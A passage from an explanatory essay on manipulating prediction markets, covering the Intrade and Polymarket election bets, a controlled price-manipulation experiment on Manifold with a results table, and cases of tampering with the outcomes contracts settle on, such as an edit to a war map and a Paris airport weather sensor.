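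Manipulation is harder to identify on a real exchange. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined trading on Intrade during the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign. A single trader placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million. Barack Obama's contract was cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair at the time, as one would expect if this trader was holding the price down. It is plausible that the trader intended to manipulate the price, since a few million dollars is little compared with a campaign's advertising budget, but overconfidence or hedging could also explain the bets.

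In October 2024 four Polymarket accounts together bet about $30 million on Donald Trump, and commentators again suspected an attempt to make a candidate look strong. Polymarket found that one French trader controlled the accounts and reported no evidence of manipulation. The trader later told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had paid for polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote. His bets won tens of millions of dollars. An outside observer in either year could see heavy buying of one candidate but could not tell, while the trading was going on, whether the buyer had private information.

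Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided the need to guess at motives by running a controlled experiment on 817 Manifold markets. Manifold users traded with play money, which they could at the time turn into charitable donations. In each market, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or did nothing. If other traders had fully corrected these changes, the 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets would have disappeared.

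| Time after the trade | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Traders corrected prices faster on questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, where they had other information. Prices on those questions moved 47% of the way back within a week, compared with 23% on other questions, although a difference this large could be due to chance. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, prices moved 37% of the way back.

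Traders learning from prices could explain why the effects of manipulation persist. In simulations by Rasooly and Rozzi, a manipulated price moves only partly back even when traders ignore it in forming their beliefs, because each trader has limited money and dislikes risk. If traders fully adopt the price as their own estimate, it doesn't move back at all. Hayek's and Grossman's traders learn from prices because prices contain other people's knowledge, but learning this way can also preserve an error introduced by a manipulator.

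These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the experimenters left out any in which a 5-point change would have cost more than about 2 dollars. The results cannot show how long a similar change would last in a presidential market with millions of dollars at stake. A follow-up in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars also found an effect that lasted the full week of observation. By contrast, when the economist Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled bets on racehorses in the 1990s, the effect on the odds seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. This may be because racegoers see many similar races and probably agree more closely on what the odds should be.

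### Changing the outcome

Someone who cannot hold a price at the wrong level may still be able to change the outcome that the contract pays on, so that the price proves correct. In October 2025, traders were betting on which words people would say during an earnings call by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, mentioned the market and read out "Bitcoin", "Ethereum" and several other words from it. He was apparently joking, but people who had bet on those words won, and the prices had become useless as forecasts of what Coinbase would discuss.

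The following month, somebody edited the Institute for the Study of War's online map of Ukraine without authorisation, so that it showed Russian forces advancing in the town of Myrnohrad. The edit appeared just before a Polymarket contract that relied on the map was due to settle. The institute removed it, and nobody has proved that whoever made it was betting. But a trader who had bought the contract expecting the edit would have been right about the payout even though the advance shown on the map had not happened.

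In April 2026, French police investigated suspected tampering with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. Allyn (2026), in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, reported for NPR that a trader had made thousands of dollars from an unusual rise in temperature there. *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike*, a Daily Beast article citing Bloomberg, reported that the readings jumped on two evenings to levels above the daytime highs. More than twice the usual amount of money was bet on the airport's temperature on those days, and one account made $21,000. Meteorologists inspected the sensors and reported suspected tampering to the airport police. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same readings.

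Ordinary tests of accuracy would not detect this kind of interference, because they compare the price with the payout. If a trader buys at 5 cents, heats the sensor and drives the price to 95 cents before the contract pays a dollar, the later price looks like a good forecast. It did predict the sensor's reading, but it was a poor guide to how warm Paris was.

The incentive to tamper grows with the money at stake. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that weather trading on Kalshi had grown by 500% in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion annually. In August 2026 the exchange announced that it would use The Weather Company's data to verify the outcomes of some of these markets. Whether that makes tampering harder depends on how many separate instruments each figure draws on, since a contract that settles on one thermometer can be manipulated by tampering with that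 thermometer alone.
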